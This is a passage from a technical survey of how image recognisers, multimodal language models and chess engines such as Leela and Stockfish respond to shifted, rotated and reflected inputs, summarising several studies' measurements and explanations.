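ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone. OpenCLIP was trained to match two billion pictures with their captions, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels on 142 million pictures. AFC is a convolutional network designed so that cyclic shifts of a picture don't change its output.

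Shifman and Weiss report that the representation changed significantly for about 40% of pictures in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. That figure counts how often a different picture became the nearest one. This is a demanding measure, because several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally close, so a slight change in the representation can change which is nearest. DINOv2's label changed for only 7% of the pictures under the worst one-pixel shift, and for 2.4% under a random one. The results also give no evidence that more training data is enough to remove the problem. ConvNeXt-L was about as stable as DINOv2 although it was trained on far fewer pictures, while OpenCLIP's label changed about as often as that of the much older ResNet-50. AFC's guarantee did not fully hold for realistic shifts, which changed its nearest picture about one time in ten.

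Their remedy, called Robust Inference by Crop Selection, needs no further training. A program scores every smaller window in the picture using only the pixels inside it, then passes the highest-scoring window to the network. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the same window usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. The score doesn't have to locate the object, and even a filter of random numbers works as long as the program always uses the same one. This is canonicalisation applied to shifts, and it leaves the rules inside the network unchanged.

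A counting argument gives the minimum success rate. If the picture is n pixels wide and the window k, the window has m = n − k + 1 possible positions along each side. When the picture can shift by up to Δ pixels either way, there are m + 2Δ positions in all, and m − 2Δ of them appear in every shifted version. If the winning window is equally likely to be anywhere, it is one of these shared windows with probability

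((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))²

Shifman and Weiss used n = 224 and k = 140, so m is 85. The result is 91% for shifts of one pixel and 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. A smaller window raises these figures but shows the network less of the scene. DINOv2 lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and ConvNeXt-L about five. For cyclic shifts, the windows can wrap around the edge too. The set of windows is then the same for every shifted version, so DINOv2 became perfectly consistent, and it lost about 0.2 points of accuracy.

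More recently, Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested whole-pixel and sub-pixel shifts on XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. It labelled 82.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 70.9% when a picture had to be labelled correctly under every cyclic shift of up to six pixels. Michaeli and Soudry then redesigned the network to filter out fine detail before each subsampling step. XCiT's attention was already suitable, because it computes its weights from sums over all positions, which cyclic shifts don't change. The new version scored 81.8% on unshifted pictures and 81.3% on the six-pixel test, and it was almost as stable under half-pixel shifts. Training took 487 hours instead of 69. The new version's stability is guaranteed only for cyclic shifts, but it was also the most stable network under realistic ones, where an ordinary vision transformer lost the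 most accuracy.

Misalignment with the subsampling grid seems a better explanation for all of these failures than rules tied to absolute coordinates. A rule that depended on fixed pixels would break under almost any shift, but these networks still label most pictures correctly and fail on a minority, many of them unusual. However, the tests do not place objects in parts of the frame where they never appeared during training, which would require control over the training data.

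### Unusual poses

An object can turn within the plane of the picture, as when a photograph hangs upside down, or out of it, as when a bus tips over and shows its roof. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied both kinds of turn by drawing detailed computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, in random poses against a plain background. The recogniser Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the drawings of objects in ordinary poses. In random poses, its median accuracy across the objects was 3%, which is the source of the paper's often-repeated statement that such networks misclassify 97% of poses.

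Distance as well as rotation contributed to this 97%, because the random positions varied how far objects were from the camera, and most of the correct answers came from close objects. In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues isolated rotation by starting from poses that the network had recognised and picking a new random angle about one axis. The label became wrong in 69% of cases when the object turned about its vertical axis, and in just over 80% for each of the other two axes. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8° to 10°. The starting poses were random, so many probably lay near the limit of what the network could recognise, and a bus in its usual pose may stay recognisable after a larger turn.

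Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated this kind of test on 38 newer networks. They chose 17 objects that an ordinary network recognised well in upright poses, and drew them at angles from 11° to 349° about one axis at a time. Accuracy averaged 29.5 percentage points lower than for upright objects, with losses ranging from 14.5 points for the best network to 45.5 for the worst. For rotations out of the plane, accuracy was lowest at 90°. One plausible reason is that a quarter-turn often exposes a side that photographs rarely show, such as the underside, whereas a half-turn leaves an outline close to a mirrored or inverted copy of the original.

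It made little difference whether a network was convolutional or a transformer, or whether it was trained with labels. Network size mattered in combination with the amount of training data. The best network, EfficientNet-L2, has 480 million weights and learned from 300 million pictures. A version with 66 million weights, trained on the same pictures by the same method, did no better than many networks trained on much smaller collections. More data wasn't enough by itself either, since the SWAG networks learned from 3.6 billion pictures and still did worse than EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that EfficientNet-L2's training included rotated and slanted copies, while SWAG's included only crops and reflections. Comparing EfficientNet-L2 with SWAG therefore can't separate the effect of scale from that of augmentation.

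Combining changes lowered accuracy further. When objects were turned about all three axes and also resized, even the best network's accuracy fell to 75%. For most networks, the combined accuracy could be predicted by multiplying the accuracy with rotation alone by the accuracy with resizing alone. A network that recognises 90% of turned objects and 80% of resized ones would be expected to recognise 72% of objects that are both turned and resized. This is a problem for any attempt to cover unusual inputs by adding examples of one change at a time, because real scenes can combine many changes.

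Newer systems have not all had the same difficulty. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) found that Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and several specialised vision networks consistently lost accuracy on such poses. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and did very well, though this may only be because it had seen more tilted and overturned objects in training.

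### Rare orientations and altered pictures

Most objects in photographs are upright, so a network trained on photographs gets few examples of, say, an inverted fire engine, and orientation helps it tell objects apart. Rarity in training could therefore explain many of these failures, and several results fit this explanation. Alcorn and colleagues found that ball-like objects, which look much the same from all sides, caused far fewer errors. Abbas and Deny found that networks whose training included rotated pictures were very robust when the whole picture was rotated, but less so when only the object was rotated.

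The background also had an effect. Weaker networks recognised a turned object more often when the background stayed upright, which suggests that they partly relied on the background to identify the object. The strongest networks did better when the background turned with the object. Abbas and Deny attribute this to the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright background. A test that turns only the object therefore measures how networks respond to this mismatch as well as to rotation.

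Because some orientations were rare in its training pictures, the network had no reason to learn a rule that holds in every direction. Its failure still shows that it lacked such a rule, since a network with one would recognise rare orientations too. Alcorn and colleagues tried adding the missing orientations by training an older network, AlexNet, on random poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on new poses of the same objects fell from nearly 100% to 7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only to 89%. The network had apparently learned what the 30 objects look like from many sides, and this knowledge hardly transferred to a different model of the same kind of vehicle.

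Some errors may come from the way the tester makes the new picture. Rotating a square picture by 90° moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position. At most other angles, the program must calculate new values between the old pixels, which slightly blurs fine detail. The picture's corners also leave the frame, and the empty corners that replace them cover about 17% of a square frame at 45°. Drawing a computer model of the object afresh at each angle avoids both problems but gives a less natural picture. Abbas and Deny found an average loss of only 5.2 points, compared with ordinary photographs, on real objects filmed by people walking round them. This test is more natural but also milder, because the people filming probably did not capture the more extreme views, such as the object from below.

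*What DINO saw* (2026) avoids resampling by using quarter-turns. The experimenters trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's features for upright pictures to do segmentation, which means labelling each part of a picture with the object it belongs to. They then transformed each test picture, computed its features, turned these back to the original orientation and gave them to the classifier. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.762 for untouched pictures and 0.760 after a cyclic shift, but only 0.476 for pictures flipped upside down and 0.456 after a quarter-turn.

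A version of the network without position embeddings scored 0.757 on untouched pictures, 0.757 after the shift and 0.436 after the quarter-turn. Rotating a picture rearranges its patches and also turns the contents of each one. Without position embeddings, the rearrangement alone doesn't lower the score, so the whole loss must come from the turned contents, such as a vertical edge that becomes horizontal. The network therefore fails under rotation without using absolute coordinates. Some of the loss may be due to the classifier, which was trained only on features of upright pictures and might have done better after training on turned ones.

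### Naming an orientation

A *multimodal* language model accepts pictures as well as text, so a tester can ask it which way a picture has been turned. Answering requires a different ability from recognising the object regardless of its orientation. If a network's representation were fully invariant under rotation, a picture and its turned copies would all produce the same numbers. The network could then only guess the orientation, and with four options it would be right 25% of the time. Neither ability guarantees the other, but a network can have both if it keeps the orientation in its representation and ignores it when naming the object.

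In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave models photographs turned counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked them to choose the angle. They removed pictures whose orientation was unclear, such as a table seen from directly above. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 50 pictures that they also gave to people.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
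| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

The human scores are slightly inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded any picture that at least two of their three human judges got wrong, but this is far from enough to explain the gap between humans and models. A perfect score on upright pictures means little by itself, since a model that always answered "0°" would also get one.

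For the three strongest models, the accuracies at 90° and 270° add up to nearly 100%, as we would expect if a model usually detected that a picture was on its side and then guessed the direction. Asking for written reasoning often only shifted the guesses. For example, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% at 90° but fell from 19% to 3% at 270°. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether a sideways picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it chose counter-clockwise more than 80% of the time, whichever way the picture had been turned. GPT-5 did better on this simpler question but was no better than the others at telling 90° from 270° in the main test.

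Insensitivity to mirror images would produce this pattern of errors, although Niu and colleagues did not test it as a cause. Let F be a left–right reflection and R a quarter-turn counter-clockwise. Then

FRx = R⁻¹Fx

If we turn a picture counter-clockwise and then reflect it, we get the mirrored picture turned clockwise. A network that represents every picture and its reflection in the same way would therefore give these two turned pictures the same representation. Since most mirrored photographs look normal, the network can't distinguish a photograph turned counter-clockwise from its mirror image turned clockwise. Upside-down pictures do not have this problem, because reflecting one gives another upside-down picture. Image networks are often trained on reflected copies, and captions seldom depend on left and right, so some insensitivity to reflection would not be surprising.

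Further training didn't solve the problem either. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but its accuracy at 90° and 270° kept oscillating, with one improving whenever the other got worse.

Orbit averaging worked better when it used a vote instead of an average. The program runs the model on all four rotated copies of the input, subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes the most common result. Whatever the starting position, two of the four copies are upright or upside down, and GPT-4o usually gets those right. With voting, its accuracy was between 80% and 88% at every angle, compared with 21% at 270° without voting. The information was therefore available from the model, but a single question often didn't obtain it. The method works only if the tester knows the possible angles in advance.

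### Comparing two views

In a mental rotation task, the viewer must decide whether two pictures show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested four families of vision transformers: one trained with labels, a version of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The pictures showed figures built from cubes, pieces of text, or fruit on a table. For each layer of each network, they trained a small classifier to make this decision from the layer's representations of the two pictures.

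The middle layers usually gave better results than the last ones, and the network trained with labels did worst of the four families. Its training rewards only naming the class, so it can discard the pose without penalty. Harder rotations lowered accuracy for all the networks. When the cube figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 network supported correct answers, and only in a narrow range of layers. For simpler rotations of a single figure, the representations in a good layer of DINOv2 or DINOv3 lay on a smooth ring where neighbouring angles had neighbouring representations, which is close to equivariance.

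Mason and colleagues argue that complete rotation invariance would be undesirable here, because it discards the object's pose. A model does need the pose to report it, but doesn't strictly need it for the mirror task. A flat spiral winds the same way however it is turned in the plane, and the opposite way in a mirror. A network that recorded only the direction of winding would be invariant under these rotations and could still solve the task. Their title credits the vision models with solving the problems, but a classifier trained on thousands of labelled pairs did the comparing. The experiment shows that the representations contain enough information for the comparison, but not that a model would use that information when asked a question.

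In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) tested language models on 40 rotation problems. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives, one of which cannot be obtained by rotating the stack. GPT-5.2 answered 50% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 37.5%, compared with 33% expected from guessing and 79% for people in an earlier study.

They then gave GPT-5.2 a program that could rotate the objects and return a picture of each new view, so the model no longer had to imagine the rotation. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 62.5% over ten runs, and a later model, GPT-5.4, scored between 45% and 52%. With only 40 problems, the difference between 50% and 62.5% is five answers, so these figures can't establish more than a modest benefit. Accuracy was much higher when the model could use a different command to reset every object to the same standard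 view, at between 85% and 97.5% depending on the wording of the instructions. The model could compare the objects once the command had aligned them, and this alignment is again canonicalisation.

Aligning the views was the difficult part. In one test, Hayashi and Hirata turned an object by 15° in each of six directions and asked GPT-5.2 to name the direction each time. It answered "right" four times and was correct only once. Six trials are very few, but a larger test gave a similar result. The language model had to use the rotation program to turn one view until it matched another, and it succeeded for only 14 of 80 pairs.

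VGGT, a transformer trained to work out camera positions, solved 41 of the same 80 pairs, so the transformer design doesn't rule out the ability. In a separate test, VGGT was correct for every rotation about the vertical axis but failed for most rotations of more than 30° within the picture plane and for objects tipped far forwards or backwards. Hayashi and Hirata attribute these errors to its training on scenes photographed the right way up.

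## Chess engines and language models tested on rotated boards

A quarter-turn of a chessboard moves every square exactly onto another, so it avoids the blurring and empty corners that complicate tests on rotated photographs. If the position has no pawns and no castling rights, the turn leaves the correct evaluation unchanged. Researchers have run this test on superhuman chess engines and on general language models, which receive the board as a line of text. The engines usually gave the rotated board nearly the same evaluation as the original, and some of the differences came from the way they search. The language models nearly always failed, and many of their answers mentioned pieces that were not on the board.

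### Why a position without pawns keeps its value

We can describe a move as a step (a, b), a columns to the right and b rows up. A knight has eight possible steps, (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1). A clockwise quarter-turn changes (a, b) to (b, −a), and a left–right reflection changes it to (−a, b). Both turn a knight's step into another knight's step. The same is true of the king, which moves one square in any direction, and of the rook, bishop and queen, whose lines of movement look the same afterwards. Some of the symmetries move bishops from light squares to dark ones, but this makes no difference because it happens to all the bishops at once.

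Let s be a position, m a legal move in it and g one of the eight symmetries. Then gm is a legal move in gs, and it leads to the g-version of the position that m leads to. Check, checkmate and stalemate depend only on which squares the pieces attack, so they carry over too. Let V(s) be the result under best play for the player to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unless the game is over,

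V(s) = maxₘ [−V(s after m)]

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Finished games have the same result on both boards, so one move earlier the players have corresponding choices with the same values. Repeating this step back to s gives V(gs) = V(s) for all eight symmetries. The argument covers the rest of the game because pawns and castling rights cannot return once they are gone.

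A single pawn is enough to break the rotational symmetry of chess. A half-turn of the board moves a white pawn from e7, one step from promotion, to d2, six steps away. A left–right reflection preserves both the pawn's direction and its distance from promotion, so only castling breaks that symmetry.

### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search. The network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and the search uses these suggestions to choose which continuations to examine. Search is measured in *nodes*, roughly the number of positions examined.

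Fluri and colleagues randomly generated 200,000 pawnless positions, with the same four pieces for each side. Leela evaluated each position and its seven transformed copies using 400 nodes per board, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1, a loss for the player to move, to 1, a win. The largest difference between a position's eight evaluations exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, 0.25 in 0.6% and 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, so at least one of the two evaluations must have been substantially wrong.

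More search reduced the failures, but slowly. With four times as many nodes, the three shares fell to 15.0%, 0.4% and 0.05%. Fluri and colleagues also used a different check, which compares the evaluations before and after Leela's own recommended move. The two should hardly differ if the move is the best one. Increasing the search from 400 nodes to 3,200 reduced failures on this check by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

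In the same check, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions at a single node, where the network works without search, and in 0.03% at 400 nodes. Because search hides these changes, the results for rotated boards may understate how much the network's own output depends on orientation.

Tests on random positions can also miss the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues searched for these with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards and selected those whose evaluation changed most under a half-turn. It then exchanged pieces between the selected boards, altered them slightly and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. At 1,600 nodes, the evaluations before and after rotation differed by more than 0.5 for 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards across three runs, compared with 0.05% of random boards. Such failures were still rare, but an opponent or tester can find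 them several times as often by searching for them.

Leela was much more stable when the two sides exchanged colours. The difference exceeded 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 20.2% for board symmetries, because that test counted a position as a failure if any of seven comparisons failed. The average failure rate for a single symmetry could be anywhere from 20.2 / 7 ≈ 2.9%, if no position failed more than one comparison, to 20.2%, if the same positions failed all seven. Even 2.9% is about seven times 0.4%, but the symmetry test also used random boards with eight pieces, which are very different from positions in master games.

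The low figure may also be partly due to how Leela receives the board. Its evaluations are always from the point of view of the player to move. If the board is also arranged from that player's side, a position and its colour-swapped copy would give the network nearly the same input, whatever it had learned. This would be canonicalisation, as with the Othello players that always play as black. Fluri and colleagues do not describe the input, so this is only a conjecture. It also can't be the whole explanation, because identical inputs should have produced almost no failures in their nearly deterministic set-up.

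### Stockfish and the order of moves

Stockfish, the other leading engine, examines far more positions than Leela and spends less time on each. It uses alpha–beta pruning to skip continuations that cannot affect the result. Fluri and colleagues tested a version that could evaluate positions with either a small neural network or a formula written by chess experts. For each method, they chose the number of nodes so that Stockfish scored about evenly against Leela at 400 nodes. They also tested the formula with the smaller number of nodes used for the network. The table shows the percentage of pawnless positions in which the largest difference between symmetric boards exceeded each threshold.

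| Engine | Nodes | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 400 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Leela | 1,600 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Stockfish, neural network | 81,000 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Stockfish, handwritten formula | 81,000 | 25.9 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Stockfish, handwritten formula | 4.1 million | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The two engines are only roughly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win once a win is likely enough, which inflates its large differences. Stockfish's handwritten formula was much less consistent than its network at 81,000 nodes, but more consistent with about fifty times as much search. A long search can therefore produce a low failure rate even if the evaluation of single positions is far from symmetric.

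The reverse can happen too, as a dispute about Stockfish's reliability showed. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation they tried, including a left–right reflection, a colour swap and, for pawnless positions, a diagonal reflection. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results, but doubted that the conditions were suitable. Stockfish had searched only ten half-moves ahead, and many of the positions were random boards, endgames or checkmate puzzles. Four titled players they interviewed all considered this search depth too low.

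Searching deeper didn't eliminate the failures on the original positions. At depths of 15 and 20 half-moves, the failure rate for colour swaps rose by about 7 percentage points, while the rates for the two reflections fell by only about 2, averaged over different limits on how far two evaluations may differ. Deeper search helped much more on positions from real games. In the original collection's roughly 600 realistic positions, the failure rate for colour swaps fell by nearly 8 points at a depth of 20. In another 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, an average of 3.4% of the left–right reflections failed at that depth, and almost none failed when the test allowed differences of more than 30 centipawns.

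The result for a single position can depend on the exact search depth. At a depth of 20, Stockfish evaluated a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games at +0.66 pawns, but evaluated the colour-swapped copy at −2.17 instead of the expected −0.66. The two evaluations agreed within the allowed limits at every depth from 12 to 19 and again from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues also searched 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case found a depth after which the violations stopped.

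They traced much of the inconsistency to the order in which Stockfish searches moves. The program lists legal moves in an arbitrary order that changes when the board is reflected. Textbook alpha–beta pruning gives the same final value in any order. But Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to decide which moves to search more deeply, and these depend on what it has already examined. At a limited depth, it can therefore explore different continuations on the original and reflected boards.

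Martin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the source code so that corresponding moves came in the same order on both boards. At a depth of ten, this eliminated the difference in 95.4% of the random positions that had shown one, and in about two-thirds of those from real games. Reordering the moves doesn't change how Stockfish evaluates a single position, so in these cases its evaluation function almost certainly gave the two boards the same score. At a depth of 20, the change eliminated the difference in only 10% of the random positions and 5% of the real ones, although in about half of each the remaining difference was small or zero. Many of the largest differences arose because Stockfish had found a forced mate on one board but not yet on the other.

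Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature and not a bug, because making the order symmetric would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. It also shows that a system can fail a transformation test even if its evaluation function respects the symmetry. Fluri and colleagues ran no comparable control on Leela, so we don't know how much its search contributed to the differences they measured.

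### Language models and rotated text

In late 2025, Hu and colleagues tested six language models that had no separate search program. They gave the models each position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation and asked for an evaluation in centipawns from White's point of view. The prompt included instructions to check first that the position was legal and to return no number if it was not, along with a note that the board might appear rotated, mirrored or with its colours swapped.

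Hu and colleagues applied each transformation to 500 positions. They counted a pair of boards as consistent if the two evaluations matched to within 300 centipawns, about the value of a bishop or knight. Pairs with a missing answer or a claim of forced mate did not count as consistent. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs. In its last column, each pair describes the same unrotated position, once in the usual notation and once in English.

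| Model | Half-turn | Left–right reflection | Colour swap | Notation and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 65.2 | 75.4 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 93.0 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0 | 71.0 | 50.0 | 88.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6 | 42.8 | 34.0 | 54.2 |

All six models failed on the half-turn, but in different ways. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, and in 352 of these the scores were more than 300 centipawns apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reported a forced mate on at least one board in between 178 and 274 pairs, although the test set excluded positions in which Stockfish had found one. Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast left at least one board unanswered in 345 and 387 pairs, respectively. Some of Kimi's answers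 were missing because calls to the provider's server failed.

The average difference between the two scores is therefore misleading. Measured by consistent pairs, GPT-5.1 and Claude did about equally badly, but the average difference was 2,531 centipawns for GPT-5.1 and 627 for Claude. Claude's average covers only 48 pairs because it leaves out mate claims and missing answers, which made up most of Claude's failures.

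### How each transformation changes the text

A small example helps explain why a half-turn might be harder to read than a reflection. White has a king on f1 and a rook on a1, and Black has only a king on g8. The notation starts with the eighth row, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for empty squares.

| Version | Text | White's king |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/R4K2 | f1 |
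| Left–right reflection | 1k6/8/8/8/8/8/8/2K4R | c1 |
| Colour swap | r4k2/8/8/8/8/8/8/6K1 | g1 |
| Half-turn | 2K4R/8/8/8/8/8/8/1k6 | c8 |
| Half-turn with colours exchanged | 2k4r/8/8/8/8/8/8/1K6 | b1 |

A half-turn reverses the whole text, whereas a left–right reflection leaves the rows in order. Hu and colleagues suggest this larger change may be one reason the half-turn was so much harder.

It can't be the only reason if the colour swap is a fair comparison. The colour swap also reverses the order of the rows and changes the case of every letter, yet four of the models were consistent on at least half the pairs. It keeps the usual look of a chess position, with Black's home rows first in the text and White's last, whereas the half-turn usually puts White's pieces where Black's normally stand. Hu and colleagues suspect that models trained on ordinary game records learn to read the notation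 in its usual form, which would make the rotated arrangement unfamiliar.

Hu and colleagues did not test models on the last version in the table, which could help distinguish between the two explanations. It reverses the text as completely as the half-turn does, but leaves White on its usual side of the board. It is also a valid symmetry for positions with pawns, as long as neither side can castle, the turn passes to the other player and the evaluation changes sign. If models did well on it, the half-turn would be difficult mainly because the two sides are in unfamiliar places, but if they did badly, the reversed text would be the more likely cause.

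### Misreading and misjudging

The clearest evidence that the models misread the boards comes from their refusals to evaluate them. Hu and colleagues collected 1,367 refusals from the six models for the rotated boards, out of a possible 3,000, and only 355 for the same boards before rotation. Of the 1,367 refusals, 1,324 described the position as illegal or impossible, and 818 of those mentioned extra kings that were not on the board.

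The prompt may have encouraged this particular complaint. It listed several kinds of illegal position, beginning with several kings of the same colour, which a model that misread the text could give as its reason for refusing. But the prompt was the same for the original boards, so it can't by itself explain why refusals nearly quadrupled after the half-turn. The models were also unreliable at detecting illegal positions in general. In another test, DeepSeek Chat gave a numerical evaluation to 279 of 500 illegal boards.

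The pairs in which a model scored both boards are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 may have misread the rotated boards without saying so, or read them correctly and misjudged them. The answers contained only scores and error messages, so we can't tell which. The test of notation against English doesn't settle this, because it used only ordinary positions. Describing the rotated boards in English would have been more informative, because the list of pieces would name each square directly and the model would not have to find it by counting along a reversed line of text.

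The positions were also difficult. Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves from the starting position and removing all the pawns, which produces boards that hardly ever occur in real play. Even before rotation, the models' evaluations differed from Stockfish's by an average of 453 to 1,340 centipawns, compared with 112 to 533 on early positions from real games. A model with evaluations this inaccurate may well give different answers to two versions of a position, even without a specific problem with rotation. Pawnless positions from real games would make a fairer test, although the large rise in refusals suggests that the half-turn also caused problems.

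The test of notation against English also gives some idea of how much the answers vary at random, because it compares two separate answers about the same position. GPT-5.1, Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on at least 93% of those pairs. But the positions were easier than the pawnless boards, so the answers about those boards may have varied more.

Five of the six models answered without first writing out any reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did write out reasoning and was consistent on only 3.6% of the rotated pairs. This is little evidence against reasoning, because Gemini also did badly on the other transformations and reached its 8,000-token limit in 144 calls. Hu and colleagues tried the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast in preliminary tests, but left it out after it used 33,107 reasoning tokens to produce a 123-token answer. A model that can reason at length could write down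 the square of every piece before evaluating the board, which might prevent many of the reading errors. The results for models that answer immediately therefore shouldn't be extended to reasoning models without a direct test.

The left–right reflection gives somewhat better evidence about evaluation, because it keeps both sides on their usual rows. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 486 of these 500 pairs, and in 120 of those 486 (about a quarter) the scores were more than 300 centipawns apart. Kimi K2 Turbo did better, with gaps this large in 35 of the 390 pairs it scored. The reflection removed castling rights in most of the pairs, but Stockfish rated the two boards within 80 centipawns of each other, so this should not account for such large gaps.

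In some of these failures, the model may still have misread the board without reporting a problem. Others may come from rules tied to particular squares, or from rules that treat left and right differently, and testing only one reflection can't distinguish these causes. A better test would have the model list the pieces on both boards before evaluating them, and count only the pairs in which it listed every piece correctly.

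## Training experiments with images

In a training experiment, the experimenter decides which objects appear at which positions and orientations, leaves out some combinations and then tests the network on those. A failure can then be traced to missing training examples. This is harder with a finished recogniser or chess engine that fails on a rotated input, because the tester rarely knows how often that orientation appeared in training. The experimenter can also test whether a network trained on some objects in every position or orientation recognises other objects in ones where they never appeared in training. For shifts, this depends largely on the network's last layers. For rotations within the picture plane, some networks transfer part of what they learned, but for rotations in depth they transfer very little.

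### Learning an object at one place

*Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) compared the effects of training data and architecture in an early experiment. Small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in a 40×40-pixel frame. One training set had 50,000 centred digits. The other had four copies each of 12,500 of these digits, shifted at random by up to ten pixels, so both sets were the same size. After training, Kauderer-Abrams moved test digits to every position in the frame and mapped how much the network's output changed. On this sensitivity map, 0 means that the shift did not change the output, and 1 means that it changed the output about as much as replacing the digit with one from another class.

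Every network trained on shifted digits, even one with a single convolutional layer, was much less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred digits. Extra layers helped only when the training digits were shifted. Kauderer-Abrams concluded that augmentation matters most and architecture second. However, the five networks in the main comparison all had a fully connected layer after the convolutions, with separate weights for each position. None averaged over all positions at the end, so the comparison did not test the architectural choice that theory suggests should matter most.

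Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, distinguish two abilities. A network may recognise a dog anywhere in a new picture because its training pictures showed dogs in every position. A network may also learn a new object at one position and then recognise it at others, which they call *online* translation invariance.

Biscione and Bowers tested whether convolutional networks could recognise objects in new positions. They trained seven networks to at least 95% accuracy on objects shrunk to 50×50 pixels and placed halfway down the left side of a black 224×224 canvas, then tested them on the same pictures elsewhere on the canvas. Most networks that started from random weights did badly, and two, AlexNet and VGG16, did no better than chance. Networks that had first trained on ImageNet always did better than those that started from random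 weights. On handwritten letters, VGG16 scored 84% with ImageNet training and about 5% without it, where chance was 3.8%.

Architecture could also make a large difference. VGG16 normally ends in fully connected layers, but when Biscione and Bowers added a step after the convolutions that averages over all places, the network reached 98% without any earlier training. ResNet-50 already has such a step but still failed, and the places where it did well and badly formed a checkerboard across the canvas. Subsampling may explain this pattern, because training at one place covers only one alignment of the object with the subsampling grid.

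Biscione and Bowers suspected that ImageNet training helped because it uses random crops, which move objects around the frame. They therefore replaced ImageNet with simpler pictures, such as digits or clothes, placed all over the canvas. This was usually enough. After learning letters at all positions and then digits at one position, VGG16 recognised 96.8% of the digits across the canvas. The method worked less well when the first pictures were simpler than the second set.

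Training at one place could also damage an invariance that the networks already had. Four networks learned to recognise drawings of three-dimensional objects everywhere, with an accuracy of about 95% or more. After further training on the same drawings at one place, their average accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%. To find out whether the networks had lost an invariance or never had one, Biscione and Bowers compared the representations in the second-to-last layer:

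I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

Here T is the average similarity between the representations of one object at two places, and U is the average similarity between those of two different objects. I is 1 if moving an object leaves its representation unchanged, and 0 if moving it changes the representation as much as replacing the object would. Before training, I was nearly always below 0.2. After the networks trained on one set of objects everywhere, I averaged 0.83 for other sets they had never seen. It fell when the networks then trained at one place. The networks had therefore learned an invariance that extended to new objects, and later training partly overwrote it.

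### Restricting some letters to part of the canvas

In the successful experiments, images from every class appeared at every position during the first stage of training. Biscione and Bowers then trained VGG16 on letters that appeared only at certain positions, and tested it on letters across the whole canvas.

| Places of the letters in training | Result on the whole canvas |
|---|---|
| 18 letters, two in each of nine areas | VGG16 recognised letters only in their own areas |
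| All letters everywhere except the upper-right quadrant | It recognised some letters in the empty quadrant, and E and Z fully |
| A to S outside the upper-right quadrant, T to Z only inside it | It recognised letters only where it had seen them |
| 1, 10, 20 or 25 letters everywhere, the others only in the upper-right quadrant | It never recognised the others outside the quadrant |

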